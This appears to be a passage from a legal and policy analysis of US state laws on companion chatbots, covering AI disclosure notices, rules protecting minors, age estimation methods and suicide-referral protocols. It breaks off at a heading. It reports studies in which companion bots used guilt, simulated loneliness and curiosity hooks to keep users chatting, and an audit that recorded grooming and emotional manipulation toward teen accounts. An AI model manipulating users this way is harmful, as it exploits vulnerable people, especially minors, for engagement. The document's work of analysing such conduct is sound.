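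Role-play is harder to judge. A user might ask a bot to play a detective from Chicago, and the bot might then describe its childhood there. The House's version covers any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice, with no exception for fiction that the user requested. A provider could reasonably let the bot keep the detective's backstory but have it drop the role whenever the user sincerely asks whether it is human. The courts would have to decide whether that satisfies the law.

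Connecticut's law does the same. Tobey and colleagues say that "several other states", which they don't name, limit the duty to minors. MultiState says that most states require providers to keep certain outputs from minors, including claims to be human or sentient.

Colorado treats minors and adults differently. Under the August draft, the state would consider whether a provider had tested its safeguards for preventing the bot from suggesting to a minor that it was human. If an adult asked whether the bot was human, the provider would have to give them a notice that the bot was AI. But the draft's disclosure rule contained no general ban on human-sounding claims to adults, so a bot that told an adult about its weekend without being asked would not clearly break the rule.

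New York has since added a broader ban for minors in a separate chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026), the law bars a bot from pretending to a minor that it is a real person, is alive or has human emotions, and from claiming a personal or romantic relationship with a minor.

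The New York restrictions apply to any account whose user's age the provider hasn't verified, so an adult who declines an age check would get the same protection as a child. The law also adds special duties toward minors, which New York's 2025 companion bot law lacks.

### What Colorado wants the notice to look like

In other states, most of the argument has been about when the notice must appear. Washington's law requires the notice to be "clear and conspicuous" but does not specify its nature, location or exact content, as Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* points out. Providers there must decide for themselves what counts as clear and conspicuous on a phone.

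Colorado's Department of Law gave much more detail in Rule 10 of its August draft. The rule's wording and number may be different in the version adopted in November. The August draft covered human review of automated decisions in Rule 7.7, but Crenshaw, commenting on the October version for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites it as Rule 8.7.

For a product with a screen, the Colorado Department of Law proposed that the label remain visible throughout the conversation, without users having to scroll, click or hover to see it. The label would have to be distinct from the conversation, in the same language as the chat or the user's account settings, and in a font at least as large as the largest other text on the interface.

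Under the font requirement, an app that displays its name in large letters at the top of the chat must make the label just as large, and on a small phone the two together could take up much of the screen. Providers might find it easiest to comply by shrinking their other text. The rule would at least prevent the familiar trick of putting the label in tiny, pale gray text under the box where the user types.

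For voice products, the draft required an audio notice louder than the conversation and in the same language. The notice had to play whenever a user asked whether the service was human, and otherwise at intervals "reasonably calculated" to keep the user aware that it was not. The draft set no fixed interval, so a child's talking toy and a hands-free assistant might need different schedules, if both count as covered chatbots.

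To judge whether the intervals were reasonable, the department would ask whether the provider had tested users' understanding that they were talking to an AI, and whether the notice supported safer decisions. It would also consider whether notices came at "meaningful points" and whether the provider had changed them after tests or product updates. A provider that picked thirty minutes and never checked the results would have a weak case that its interval was reasonable.

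For adults, the draft required a notice at the start of the first interaction on each calendar day. After that, the provider could either give a reminder at least every three hours or show the permanent label. A provider that wanted a single design could show the label to everyone, and then it wouldn't have to time adults' conversations.

Under general rules on communication, notices also had to be in plain language, readable on small screens, accessible to people with disabilities, and suited to users' vulnerabilities. A notice about "probabilistic generative outputs" would probably not meet these rules on a product popular with 13-year-olds. Companies may object on constitutional grounds that the state is dictating their speech.

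### Do reminders work?

The case for reminders is that people who forget they are talking to a machine may come to depend on it. The findings in Washington's House bill made this argument about children in particular, stating that companion bots may blur the line between human and artificial interaction, which could lead to emotional dependency. Reminders should help if confusion causes the attachment, but they will help much less if users become attached to something they already know is a machine.

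Sewell Setzer's case suggests that this can happen. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that he knew the Character.AI bot was not a real person, and that a message above his chats stated that everything the characters said was made up. That message was close to the permanent notice that Colorado's draft describes. One case can't show that labels never help, but this one seriously weakens the idea that a label is enough.

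Experiments have had mixed results. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people talk to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who talked about their feelings benefited about equally whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person.

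Labels did change people's reactions in a much larger project, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025). Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, some labeled as coming from a human and others from an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them.

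A notice might therefore make a companion bot feel a little less caring, which could weaken a user's attachment. But that is a guess about long relationships based on reactions to short exchanges. Neither project tested the repeated reminders that these laws require every hour or every three hours, or followed teenagers who had already spent months with a companion bot.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could do harm. People who seek out a companion bot generally know what it is, so they learn nothing new from the notice. If they are lonely or distressed, it may painfully remind them that the only one listening isn't a person. They add that people may confide in a bot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them, in which case a reminder could encourage the attachment it is supposed to prevent.

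Their argument seems strongest for adults and older teenagers. Younger children may be confused. Scary Mommy's article cites surveys in which children aged 11 to 16 couldn't clearly explain what AI is, and many thought that chatbots had human-like consciousness and emotions, so a notice could teach them something. But a child can accept that a bot is not human and still believe that it loves them. New York's ban on chatbots claiming to have human emotions addresses that belief more directly than an hourly notice does.

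The wording and timing of a reminder could also reduce the risk. California's reminder to minors at least suggests that they take a break. A reminder sent on a timer can arrive at a very bad moment, such as just after a user has described a terrible day. Colorado's draft addressed this problem with a question about whether audio notices came at meaningful points, but a fixed deadline every hour or every three hours gives a provider less freedom to wait for a better moment. The provider can still send a reminder early, before the conversation turns to something painful, if its software can predict this.

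## What must providers do differently for minors?

Most of the twelve laws restrict what a bot may say to minors and do with them, because a notice that the bot isn't human doesn't stop it from flirting with a teenager or begging them to stay. The states broadly agree on the aims of the four kinds of duty that Tobey and colleagues identify, but their wording differs enough that a reply Connecticut restricts may be allowed under California's SB 243.

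### Sexual content and romance

According to Mondaq, SB 243 requires a provider to keep its bot from generating visual sexually explicit material for a known minor and from "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A text-only explicit story seems to fall outside both prohibitions, as long as the bot doesn't urge the minor to act on it. California's newer requirements for children's companion bots also apply.

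The House version of Washington's bill covers written conversation, requiring reasonable measures against "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue with minors". Connecticut's Act goes further, covering "any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction" with a minor. A bot could still help a student with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, since that is not a romantic interaction with the student, but acting out the romance with the student would be much riskier.

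Colorado requires providers to take "technically feasible measures" against explicit sexual content. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, they must also have a protocol for the bot to stop engaging when a prompt concerns sexual conduct with a minor.

### Points, streaks and other rewards

Colorado prohibits providers from giving a minor "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to increase engagement. People tend to keep going when they can't tell which attempt will be rewarded, as slot machine players do. Psychologists call rewarding people this way variable reinforcement.

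Under Rule 11.2 of the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, rewards include leaderboards, badges, login streaks, prizes for spinning a wheel or answering trivia, and extra features that a user unlocks by spending more time on the service. The department could also consider whether a reward lengthens a minor's sessions or brings the minor back more often. The final rules may differ.

The draft rule's list of rewards fits the statute imperfectly. The list includes login streaks, but the statute bans rewards only if they come at unpredictable intervals. A streak is usually predictable because it goes up by one each day the user opens the app. A provider could therefore defend an ordinary streak, though not a surprise bonus on a random day. Healthier Colorado (2026), the advocacy group that led the campaign for the bill, announced that providers could not use "points, streaks, badges, or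 rewards" to intentionally increase minors' engagement. Parents who read that would expect a broader ban than the one in the draft rule.

Oregon's rule on rewards looks broader than Colorado's. Mondaq describes a duty to prevent reward systems that give minors an incentive to keep interacting with the bot, and doesn't mention that it covers only unpredictable rewards. Connecticut's Act has no separate rule on reward points, but providers must prevent statements designed to suggest that a minor should return frequently. These could include a warning that a streak is about to end.

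### Emotional dependence

Washington's rule targets "manipulative engagement techniques", which the House version defines as techniques that cause the bot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Mondaq and Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* between them describe these examples from the law:

- prompting a minor to come back for emotional support or companionship
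- excessive praise
- imitating a romantic partner
- simulating distress when a minor tries to end a chat, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from other people or dependence on the bot
- encouraging a minor to keep things from adults
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

Connecticut's list is almost the same, but two differences make its rule easier for a provider to satisfy. First, Connecticut's list is complete, while Washington's only gives examples, so a provider in Washington also has to consider techniques the list doesn't name. Second, Connecticut's rule applies only to a technique "intended to extend interaction". A company could argue that its bot praises everyone because users rated flattering answers highly in training, and that nobody intended the praise to lengthen chats.

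Colorado's statute is more abstract. It requires reasonable measures to prevent a response that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". Read literally, "simulates" describes a bot that acts as if it needs the user, but the greater danger is the user becoming dependent on the bot. The August draft covers both, since the department would ask whether a provider had tested for replies that present the bot as uniquely able to understand a child.

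The General Assembly's summary applies the "technically feasible" standard to both sexual content and emotional dependence. The draft rules and DLA Piper both use "reasonable measures" for emotional dependence. The draft rules are safer to rely on because they cite the exact subsection.

Washington and Oregon restrict manipulative techniques, but SB 243 has no comparable rule. Complying with SB 243 is not enough to comply in either state, as Morgan Lewis warned companies in April.

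The table shows how four laws would treat the same behavior toward a known 15-year-old. "Restricted" means the provider must take measures to prevent the behavior.

| Bot's behavior | California (SB 243) | Colorado | Connecticut | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a sexually explicit story | Probably no rule if it is only text | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Plays the user's boyfriend on a chaste first date | No rule | Probably restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
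| Answers "goodbye" with "Don't go, I'll be so lonely" | No rule | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Awards bonus points at random for chatting | No rule | Banned | No specific rule | Not a named example, but the list is open |

### Controls for parents and teenagers

Connecticut requires providers to offer minors and their parents tools to manage "screen time and account settings" before letting a minor use the bot. Colorado's summary refers to "privacy and account settings" but not screen time. Under that wording, a parent might be able to stop a company from training its models on a child's chats but have no way to end those chats at 10 p.m.

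It is also unclear which Colorado parents get these tools. According to the sponsors' press release, EIN Presswire's *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*, the law requires parental controls if children under 13 can use the chatbot. Rule 11.5 of the August draft would require tools for the parents of any minor. If the press release is right about the statute, a company could argue that the draft rule adds a duty to parents of teenagers that the legislature didn't impose.

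Rule 11.5 would affect companion bots most through its default settings. A minor's account would have to start with the most protective settings, under which the bot could not retain information from earlier sessions and the company could not train on the minor's personal data. Memory is a large part of what makes a bot feel like a companion. Under these defaults, if a 14-year-old in Colorado told a bot on Monday about a fight with a friend, the bot would not remember it on Tuesday.

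Memory may not stay off for long, because the draft gives the controls to the minor as well as the parent and doesn't require a parent's consent to turn memory on. The same 14-year-old could presumably turn it on in the settings menu, and an app could keep suggesting it. The draft also lets a provider keep data for the minimum period it needs to protect a minor or meet other legal and safety obligations. Without that exception, a bot that kept no data between sessions might not detect that a user talks about self-harm week after week.

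### New York and Rhode Island

In the lawyers' comparison, only New York's and Rhode Island's laws add no duties toward minors. New York's 2025 law requires the same notices and crisis protocol for users of every age. This protects teenagers without requiring providers to identify them, but it allows a bot to be flirtatious or clingy as long as it shows the notices.

New York is no longer an exception, because a separate chatbot law it enacted in October 2026 restricts what bots may tell minors. The lawyers' description of New York's 2025 law is still correct, since that law has no special rules for minors. Rhode Island is now the only one of the twelve states without such rules, if the lawyers read its law correctly.

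### Measures to prevent harm, or a ban on capable bots

Most of these duties require a provider to take reasonable measures to prevent forbidden replies. If one gets through anyway, a court asks whether the provider's measures were reasonable. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), a client alert from May, describes a much stricter Connecticut rule that bans providing a bot to anyone under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

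The list in that alert includes encouraging self-harm or illegal activity, interacting romantically, giving rewards on a variable schedule, and prioritizing validating a user's beliefs over accuracy. The firm warned that the law might effectively ban chatbots for minors, because companies struggle to build reliable guardrails into language models. It compared the text to AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025 partly because he feared the same result.

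Connecticut never enacted that test. DLA Piper was probably reading an older version of the bill. The Senate amended the bill before it became Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and the amendment already had the final Act's "industry standards" test (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). DLA Piper described a 67-page law, but the amendment is 71 pages long and the Act is 74.

Two states' legislatures have considered versions of the "capable of" test, and others may do the same. If a bot gives minors a forbidden reply once in every 100,000 conversations, and minors have a million conversations with it each day, it will produce about ten forbidden replies a day, or 3,650 a year. If the failures occur at random, a teenager who has ten conversations a day has about a 3.6% chance of seeing at least one in a year. In practice, failures probably cluster among teenagers who talk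 about sex, loneliness or self-harm, so their risk is higher.

Under a reasonable-measures law, this provider has a good defense if it tested the bot, watched for complaints and fixed the problems it found. The defense weakens if the same fault keeps recurring or if a cheap filter would have caught it. A low failure rate helps, but it doesn't excuse a provider that ignored a parent's report.

Connecticut's enacted test adds a comparison with other companies. If a provider's bot fails once in 100,000 conversations and competitors' bots fail once in a million, the difference may suggest that the provider's measures fall short. If competitors do no better, the provider probably passes, even though ten teenagers a day still get a harmful reply. The companion bot sections don't define "industry standards". Tobey and colleagues say that groups such as Common Sense Media and the Better Business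 Bureau are now writing voluntary standards, and a court might turn to one of those.

Under the "capable of" test, the provider would probably have broken the law before the first bad reply, because the violation is offering the bot to minors at all. The 99,999 harmless conversations would not be a defense. The provider could argue that a one-in-100,000 event isn't "reasonably foreseeable", but that is hard to defend when the event happens ten times a day. Unless it could build a bot that never failed, its safest course would be to bar minors.

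The "capable of" wording could also discourage companies from testing their bots. If a bot fails once in 100,000 conversations, a company that tries 10,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, it would need roughly 300,000 conversations without a failure. Running those tests is evidence of care under a reasonable-measures law, but under the "capable of" wording, a single failure would give the company written proof that its bot was capable of harm, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that it not test at all. The wording Connecticut enacted therefore seems better than the one it dropped, provided that someone keeps the industry standard from sinking to whatever companies already do.

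### Evidence on manipulation and teenagers' wellbeing

The best support for restricting manipulative techniques comes from research on how companion bots respond when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on the six most downloaded companion apps. The bots responded to 37% of these farewells with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. One of the apps, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companion bots can work without them.

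The same researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral reply. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, which gives companies some business reason to stop using them.

These results closely match Washington's ban on simulated distress, but appeals to curiosity are harder to fit into the statutes. A bot that says "Before you go, there's something I have to tell you" expresses no loneliness or guilt. A Washington court could still treat the line as a manipulative technique that the statute doesn't name, while Connecticut's law would cover it only if it counted as a statement designed to discourage a break. The participants were adults. It seems likely that teenagers are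 at least as easy to keep in a conversation, but the experiments didn't test that.

In 2025, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative had adult researchers spend 50 hours talking to Character.AI bots on accounts registered to teenagers. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation.

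The groups campaign for stricter rules and their researchers were looking for problems, so the count doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager would encounter them. It does show that a minor's account gave weak protection at the time. A bot that failed that often would have difficulty meeting any of the three legal tests, and the hypothetical bot that fails once in 100,000 conversations would be a great improvement. Character.AI voluntarily ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, so the results no longer describe what it offers them. A "capable of" test would have pushed the company toward the same change.

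The research on wellbeing is less conclusive. A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, published in 2025, randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice. Participants who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence and less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result doesn't show whether heavy use made them lonely or loneliness led them to use it more.

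*The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, has the same weakness. It surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and found lower wellbeing among those who used the bots for companionship, especially if they used them intensively and had little support from other people. But earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion bot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least over short periods.

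All three projects studied adults. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of teenagers found that about a third of those who used companion bots had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. This is a reason to worry about isolation, but the survey can't show whether those teenagers would otherwise have talked to a parent or to nobody. The evidence therefore supports rules against particular tricks, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, better than it supports the claim that companion bots harm most teenagers who use them.

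### Too weak or too vague?

Lori and Avery Schott, whose 18-year-old daughter Annalee died by suicide in 2020, told legislators that Colorado's chatbot bill would give parents a "false sense of safety", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026). They argued that the bill let technology companies regulate themselves and shielded them from liability.

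Parents seeking a stronger Colorado law object mainly to the words "technically feasible". *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they gathered in October to ask for a stronger law in 2027. Lori Schott called the phrase a "get-out-of-jail card", since a company could simply decide that a protection wasn't feasible. Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta, asked for a framework that would evolve with the technology.

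The bill's sponsors replied that the wording follows Colorado's existing requirements for landlords and for companies that hold consumer data. Healthier Colorado denied that the standard lets a company decide for itself what is feasible, and said providers must "exhaust every effort available" to protect children from sexual exploitation. The group also told Wilson that it had pushed for more than the governor signed.

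The August draft supports the sponsors on who judges feasibility. The Department of Law would do so, and it could consider whether the company could have chosen not to release the bot. But the parents are right that the statute leaves much to the department, and a later attorney general could interpret the same words far more leniently.

Critics on the other side say that companies can't tell what the laws require. In February 2026 the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told Washington's legislature that vague definitions in the bill would make compliance "a guessing game". Its comment, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features and warned that heavier duties toward known minors would push companies to check everyone's age. Business groups in Colorado made a related complaint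 in October, when they asked the attorney general to revisit the proposed rules because the rules might conflict with existing laws and companies had little time left to comply (Grande, 2026, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

The charge of vagueness is strongest against "excessive praise". A tutor bot that tells a struggling student "Great work!" after every answer might be encouraging or excessive, and neither Washington's examples nor Connecticut's list shows how to measure the difference. The charge is weaker against the rule on goodbyes, because a company can have its bot say goodbye to test users thousands of times and count how often it tries to make them feel guilty, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

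Others worry that the rules will take something useful away from teenagers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, partly because it would cut minors off from chatbots. IAPP's Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote that laws like Washington's "seek to regulate loneliness" by defining what a healthy relationship with a machine looks like. Washington's law does this for minors, but it still lets them talk to companion bots and requires providers to keep the bots from making it hard to leave.

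## How must a provider find out that a user is a minor?

A provider can protect teenagers from a flirtatious or clingy bot only if it can tell them apart from adults. A 15-year-old who signs up with a false birth date may get none of the protections. Laws that impose duties toward minors therefore need a knowledge standard, which sets how sure a provider must be that a user is under 18 before those duties apply.

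### Knowledge standards, from weakest to strongest

An actual knowledge standard requires the least of a provider. California's SB 243 uses this standard, so the provider owes its duties toward minors only to users it knows are under 18. Washington's law applies when the provider knows a user is a minor, and also when it directs the bot at minors. A company that markets a bot to schoolchildren there can't avoid these duties by saying it didn't know who was using it.

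A company clearly knows a user's age if her birth date is on her account, but it may not if she only mentions her age in a chat. If a user tells the bot that she is in ninth grade, the company's software has processed the message but no employee has read it. A court would have to decide whether the company "knows" her age.

Under a standard of reasonable certainty, the duties begin when the evidence leaves the company nearly sure that the user is a minor, even if the user never says so. A "reason to know" standard goes further, because the duties begin once the company has information that would lead a sensible person to conclude that the user is probably a minor. Most of the laws go this far, according to Tobey and colleagues, but SB 243 does not.

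None of these standards makes a provider look for minors it hasn't noticed. The age-estimation duties in Colorado and Georgia do.

Georgia requires age checks only in proportion to the risk that a user will reach sexually explicit features. A homework bot with strong filters might need little or no checking, while an app that sells erotic role-play would need a reliable method. But almost any language model may write something explicit if a user tries hard enough, so companies and the state could disagree about which features count. Other harms don't count toward the risk, so a provider may have no duty to check ages for a bot that avoids sexual content but begs users not to leave.

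Colorado has no such limit. The Colorado General Assembly describes a duty to estimate the age of any consumer who "has or opens an account or profile". The draft rules of August 2026 referred to "account holders or users", which could also include someone who chats without signing up. A provider knows very little about such a visitor, so it would be hard to estimate their age without asking for more information.

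According to Ashurst Perkins Coie, California's newer requirements for companion chatbots available to children include age assurance, a general term for estimating or verifying a user's age. New York's law of October 2026 also requires it. Both came after the September analysis, so a provider that relied on that analysis would plan for age checks in too few states.

### Colorado's Rule 9

Colorado's Department of Law set out the most detailed requirements in Rule 9 of its August draft. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) highlights changes in the October revision to the rules on automated decisions, not age checks. The department adopted the final rules in November, but the attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion before the state could file and publish them, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act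 Update* (2026). As with the disclosure rule, the adopted rule's wording and number may differ from the draft.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* set nine conditions that a method of estimating age had to meet. A provider could not rely solely on the age a user typed in, on terms of service that bar minors, or on a payment method that minors can use. It could ask for government identification, but it had to offer an alternative.

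The draft also required the method to be "reasonably effective" at identifying users under 18, with test results in line with industry rates. It gave no percentage, so it has the same weakness as Connecticut's "industry standards" test.

The draft required providers to use any age signals that a phone's operating system or an app store sends under applicable law. These signals can be wrong, for instance when a parent sets up a child's phone in the parent's own name, so the draft also barred providers from willfully disregarding reliable evidence that contradicted the signals.

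The provider had to reassess the age estimate it made at sign-up when new signals appeared in the user's account settings, payments, behavior or conversations, and to respond when someone reported that a user was a minor. This is in tension with another of the nine conditions, which told providers to collect only the data they need to assess age and to delete it as soon as the law allows. A company that deleted a user's selfie right after checking it could still have to monitor months of private conversation for signs of age.

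If a check was inconclusive, the provider could not use it to decide that the user was an adult. The draft did not expressly require the provider to treat that user as a minor, but a cautious provider has few options besides applying the protections for minors or offering another check.

The draft named four "generally accepted" methods:

- a system that meets ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age assurance
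- a cryptographic proof that the user is or isn't a minor, which reveals nothing else about the user
- a match between a government ID and a live photo or video of the user
- an assessment of the online history attached to a verified email address

A method on this list still had to meet the nine conditions. For example, a company that offered only the ID match would break the rule against making identification the only option. The department would also consider a company's size and resources, and the cost and effectiveness of the available tools, so it could expect more of OpenAI than of a two-person startup.

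Rule 9 also listed factors the department would consider in deciding whether a provider had "willfully disregarded clear and convincing information" that a user was a minor. They included ignoring a parent's complaint and using a sign-up form that automatically fills in an adult birth date. Another was failing to act on a user's own statement of age, on repeated talk of high school, or on role-play in which the user always plays the child. The draft printed that last factor twice, word for word, which suggests that the department wrote it in a hurry.

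For Colorado, this largely answers the question about the ninth grader at midnight. The company can't defend itself by saying that only its software processed her message. But the same signals can wrongly suggest that an adult is a minor. A chemistry teacher may discuss tenth-grade homework every evening, and an adult may play the child to rehearse a difficult talk with a parent.

### How the methods work, and how often they fail

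Facial age estimation software estimates a user's age from a selfie, using patterns learned from photographs of people whose ages are known. It doesn't need to identify the user. Many systems also prompt the user to move or turn, which makes it harder to pass by holding up a picture of someone older.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a test of six such programs in May 2024. On a set of visa photos, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in a 2014 test. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. NIST has kept testing new programs, and the best may now be more accurate. But officials took the photos in that test under fairly controlled conditions, and a teenager's selfie in a dark bedroom is probably harder to judge.

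With an average error of about three years, age estimation can distinguish most 10-year-olds from most 30-year-olds, but it can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Companies can add a buffer, for example by asking anyone who looks younger than 25 for further proof of age. This catches more minors, but it also means asking a large share of adults aged 18 to 24 for proof, which would be a serious drawback for an app whose customers are mostly in their early twenties.

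Account signals require nothing new from the user. Software can look at how old an account is, when its owner is active and what the phone or app store reports. It can also search conversations for mentions of school, parents or age. These methods can run continuously, so they may eventually catch a minor who got past a check at sign-up. But they have little data on a new account, and NIST's results for faces don't measure the accuracy of these methods.

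A cryptographic proof uses a known birth date instead of estimating the user's age. An institution that already has the birth date, such as a licensing agency, issues a digital credential. The user's phone then proves to the chatbot company that the date is more than 18 years ago without revealing the date or the user's name. This suits a companion app because people may not want their legal names linked to what they tell it. Adults without a suitable credential can't use this method, and a child with a parent's unlocked phone might still get through.

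### What companies do

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how usage changes over time. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the version for minors. An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI's default for uncertain cases is close to what Colorado's draft would require after an inconclusive result.

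Character.AI adopted its own model and outside tools, including Persona's, to check users' ages when it ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18. In December 2025, it described software that flags users who say in a chat that they are younger, so the company can review and close their accounts. Under Colorado's draft, the age limit in Anthropic's terms would not be enough without such detection.

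### One tool and 100,000 users

Suppose an app has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are minors. Its tool flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 8% of the adults. It finds 9,000 minors, misses 1,000 and flags 7,200 adults. Adults make up 44% of everyone flagged, even though the tool classifies more than nine in ten users correctly.

The table compares this result with a stricter setting of the same tool and with an app that has fewer minors.

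| Users and tool | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% minors; flags 90% of minors and 8% of adults | 1,000 | 7,200 | 44% |
| 10% minors; flags 98% of minors and 25% of adults | 200 | 22,500 | 70% |
| 2% minors; flags 90% of minors and 8% of adults | 200 | 7,840 | 81% |

The stricter setting finds 800 more minors but flags 15,300 more adults. Whether it is worth using depends mainly on what happens to those adults. Many people would accept adults losing a few features until they take a selfie if that protects 800 more minors. The case for the stricter setting is much weaker if the app locks adults out until they upload a passport.

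What a company owes a flagged user can also depend on the state's knowledge standard. In the first row, a flagged user has about a 56% chance of being a minor. That probably gives the company reason to know, but it is well short of reasonable certainty. In a state that requires actual knowledge, the company could argue that it has only a guess and owes the user nothing until it learns more.

Colorado's position is less clear. "Clear and convincing" normally means highly probable, so a 56% chance would not normally meet that standard. But the draft lists ignoring an estimate that a user is under 18 as a factor in finding willful disregard, so a provider there would be unwise to dismiss such an estimate without a second check.

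### The dispute over checking everyone

Child safety advocates object that weak standards reward companies for not checking users' ages. Under an actual knowledge standard, a company that builds a good age-detection tool owes duties to all the thousands of minors it finds, while a competitor that never checks owes them to far fewer. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, endorsed "strong, privacy-protective age assurance" in the New York State Senate announcement of the bill that became the state's new law.

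Industry and privacy groups object that a company can't identify minors without examining adults too. The Chamber of Progress opposed Hawaii's bill partly for this reason. In comments to Colorado's attorney general in July, NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, asked for practical methods that protect privacy and free expression. The Future of Privacy Forum, or FPF (2026), wanted the state's age estimation rules to be flexible.

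Collecting IDs to check users' ages puts their privacy at risk. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked an outside firm that handled its customer support and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. A rule that requires prompt deletion, as Colorado's draft did, reduces this risk but can't protect an image that a contractor wrongly keeps.

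Both sides are right about the incentives, but some ways of checking everyone are more intrusive than others. In the example above, the tool analyzes the chats of all 100,000 users, but only 16,200 of them are asked for anything more. Analyzing chats may be more intrusive on a companion app than elsewhere, because people tell these bots things they tell nobody else. A single selfie, deleted immediately, could be less invasive.

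New York's law is meant to keep providers from benefiting when they don't check users' ages, without penalizing every mistake. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a provider must use a reasonable method to determine age. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. It must also delete the data from each age check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires otherwise.

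Yet the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the provider actually knows is a minor. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business group opposing an earlier version, called this a contradiction. The two parts can still work together. A provider must run the check, but if a minor gets past a sound one, the provider can argue that it isn't liable because it lacked actual knowledge. Scary Mommy's report that the restrictions also cover unverified accounts fits this reading, since a provider would then gain nothing by skipping the check.

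Vermont, which isn't one of the twelve states, gives companies a way to avoid the data collection. Its rules on online services for minors require age checks only where reasonably necessary, and a business can skip them if it treats every user as a minor, according to Mayer Brown's *Vermont’s Final AADC Rules* (2026). A companion app could do the same by giving everyone the teenage version and checking the ages only of users who ask for the adult one. Rule 9 of Colorado's August draft had no such exception, so a company that gave every user the full protections for minors might still have had to estimate their ages.

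## What must a provider do when a user speaks of suicide or self-harm?

The crisis protocol covers adults and minors alike, while the duties toward minors depend on what a provider knows about a user's age. All twelve laws require detection and referral, but they differ on what happens if the user keeps talking about suicide after the referral and how much the provider must report to the state about its results.

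### From detection to referral

When a user tells a companion bot that they no longer want to be alive, the provider's software first has to recognize the message as a sign of risk. It might search for certain phrases, run a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort messages into categories), or rely on the chatbot's own language model. Phrase lists take little computing power, but they miss indirect statements and flag harmless ones, such as jokes about dying of embarrassment.

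The bot must then refer the user to a crisis service. This is usually 988, the national suicide and crisis line, which people can call or text. New York's law lists 988 and crisis text lines as examples.

Several laws also restrict what the bot may write. California's SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the referral is one part of that protocol. Washington's law requires measures against output that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's law, justified it partly by saying that chatbots had "encouraged suicide attempts," according to Colorado Politics. New York's 2025 law has no separate rule on such output, but it does require "addressing" the risk, and a bot that gave a user the 988 number and then agreed that their life was hopeless would hardly meet that requirement.

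California and Washington also require providers to publish details of the protocol on their websites. Parents and researchers can then test the bot and compare its responses with the published details.

Tobey and colleagues point out that the states usually make the protocol, unlike the other duties, a condition of offering a bot at all. New York makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without one. The state can therefore act against a company that has no protocol without finding a user who came to harm or proving that a bad reply caused it.

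It is easier to check that a protocol exists than that it works. A provider could write a careful protocol but use a detector that misses half of the users at risk. New York's law partly addresses this problem by requiring "reasonable efforts" at detection, and the states that require annual reports try to address it by collecting figures.

### After the first referral

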